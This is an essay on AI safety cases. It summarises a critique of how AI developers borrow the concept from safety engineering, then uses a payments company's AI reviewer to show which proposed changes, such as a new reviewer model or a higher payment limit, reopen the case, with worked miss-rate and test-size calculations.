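Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that developers of advanced AI have borrowed the term "safety case" from other industries but little of the practice. Typically, a developer finishes a model, tests it and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing dangerous. Safety engineers instead start by listing hazards. They remove those they can, reduce the others and record who accepted the remaining risk. They maintain the case from the first design until the system goes out of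 service. The paper's example is an aircraft, which is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety.

This matters because advocates of AI safety cases often point to the long use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues say that history no longer supports AI safety cases if developers leave out the methods those industries used. They also object to separate safety cases for stages such as a model's initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

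Buhl and colleagues had already described the safety case in 2024 as a living document that a developer should begin during design and update after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the treatment brief. AI developers can't trace a model's behaviour to design decisions the way engineers can with an aircraft, so they have to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on such unpredictable systems.

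Following established safety-case practice more closely may not produce better results. Habli, who co-wrote the criticism, reported with other colleagues in 2025 that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. The Nimrod had a safety case, and it didn't prevent the accident.

The criticism is most persuasive about changes. A case made up of test results from release day gives little help in deciding whether a later edit matters. A list of hazards is more useful because it links each part of the system to the harm it prevents. For example, the payments company's list might link the daily cap for each supplier to the danger of split invoices. If someone then asks to remove the cap because it delays a few honest suppliers, the list shows why the cap exists.

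This list of hazards also guards against the main danger of modular cases, which is missing hazards that arise between parts, as the Nimrod's fire did. Someone has to search for these hazards across the whole system, even if the company later divides the argument into modules.

### Five changes at the payments company

The four claims settle most proposals quickly.

| Proposed change | Claims it affects | Verdict |
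|---|---|---|
| New tone for the reviewer's reasons | None if a separate model writes them, otherwise the miss rate | The case stays closed, but an edit to the reviewer's prompt has to pass the usual test |
| New definition of "high" risk | Miss rate, warning | Reopen both claims and get approval |
| New reviewer model | Miss rate, warning | Reopen both claims, unless an approved plan covers the replacement |
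| Payment limit raised to 50,000 dollars | Limit, miss rate | Reopen the whole case, because the objective no longer follows |
| One of two reviewers removed | Miss rate, warning | Reopen both claims and test the remaining reviewer alone |

Changing the tone of the reviewer's reasons does not reopen the safety case now, because the case covers only payments that no person approved. It includes no claim about how well finance staff judge the larger ones. If the company later relies on their judgment, the case will need a fifth claim. A reassuring tone could then reopen it, since staff read the reviewer's reasons before they decide.

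**New definition of "high" risk.** The narrower definition in the earlier example would bring the expected loss to three times the objective. A broader definition also needs a new test, but is more likely to pass. If the new wording also changes which payments count as bad, staff must relabel the test set before running the test.

The company can plan for replacing the reviewer model, because providers regularly retire old models. Its plan could allow a new model that misses at most five of 91 bad payments held out from tuning, and whose recall stays within a set margin of the original reviewer's. Staff would then restart the monitoring, since the new model has its own normal miss rate. The safety case contains no claim about false alarms, so a very strict model could pass and still leave hundreds of suppliers waiting. The company should set a separate limit on false alarms.

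**Higher payment limit.** With a limit of 50,000 dollars, the reviewer could miss at most 2% of bad requests to keep the company's expected loss at 20,000 dollars. To show this with 90% confidence, the reviewer would have to catch all 114 bad payments in a test. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 5% would have only a 0.3% chance of passing. The test would also need many payments between 10,000 and 50,000 dollars, a range in which a person had always made the final decision. The company could instead accept a larger loss, but that would change the objective, and whoever is accountable for the money should decide whether to do so.

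Suppose the company had two reviewers, stopped a payment if either objected, and then removed one reviewer. Each had missed four of the 20 bad requests a day, but they often missed different ones, so on average only 1.6 got past both, a joint miss rate of 8%. With one reviewer, the miss rate rises to 20% and the expected loss to 40,000 dollars a day. If the company recorded each reviewer's verdicts separately in its tests, it can calculate the remaining reviewer's miss rate from those records. If it recorded only the joint result, it has no evidence about either reviewer alone and has to run a new test.

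If the company wants to make two of these changes at once, it should also test them together, because separate tests don't cover the combination.
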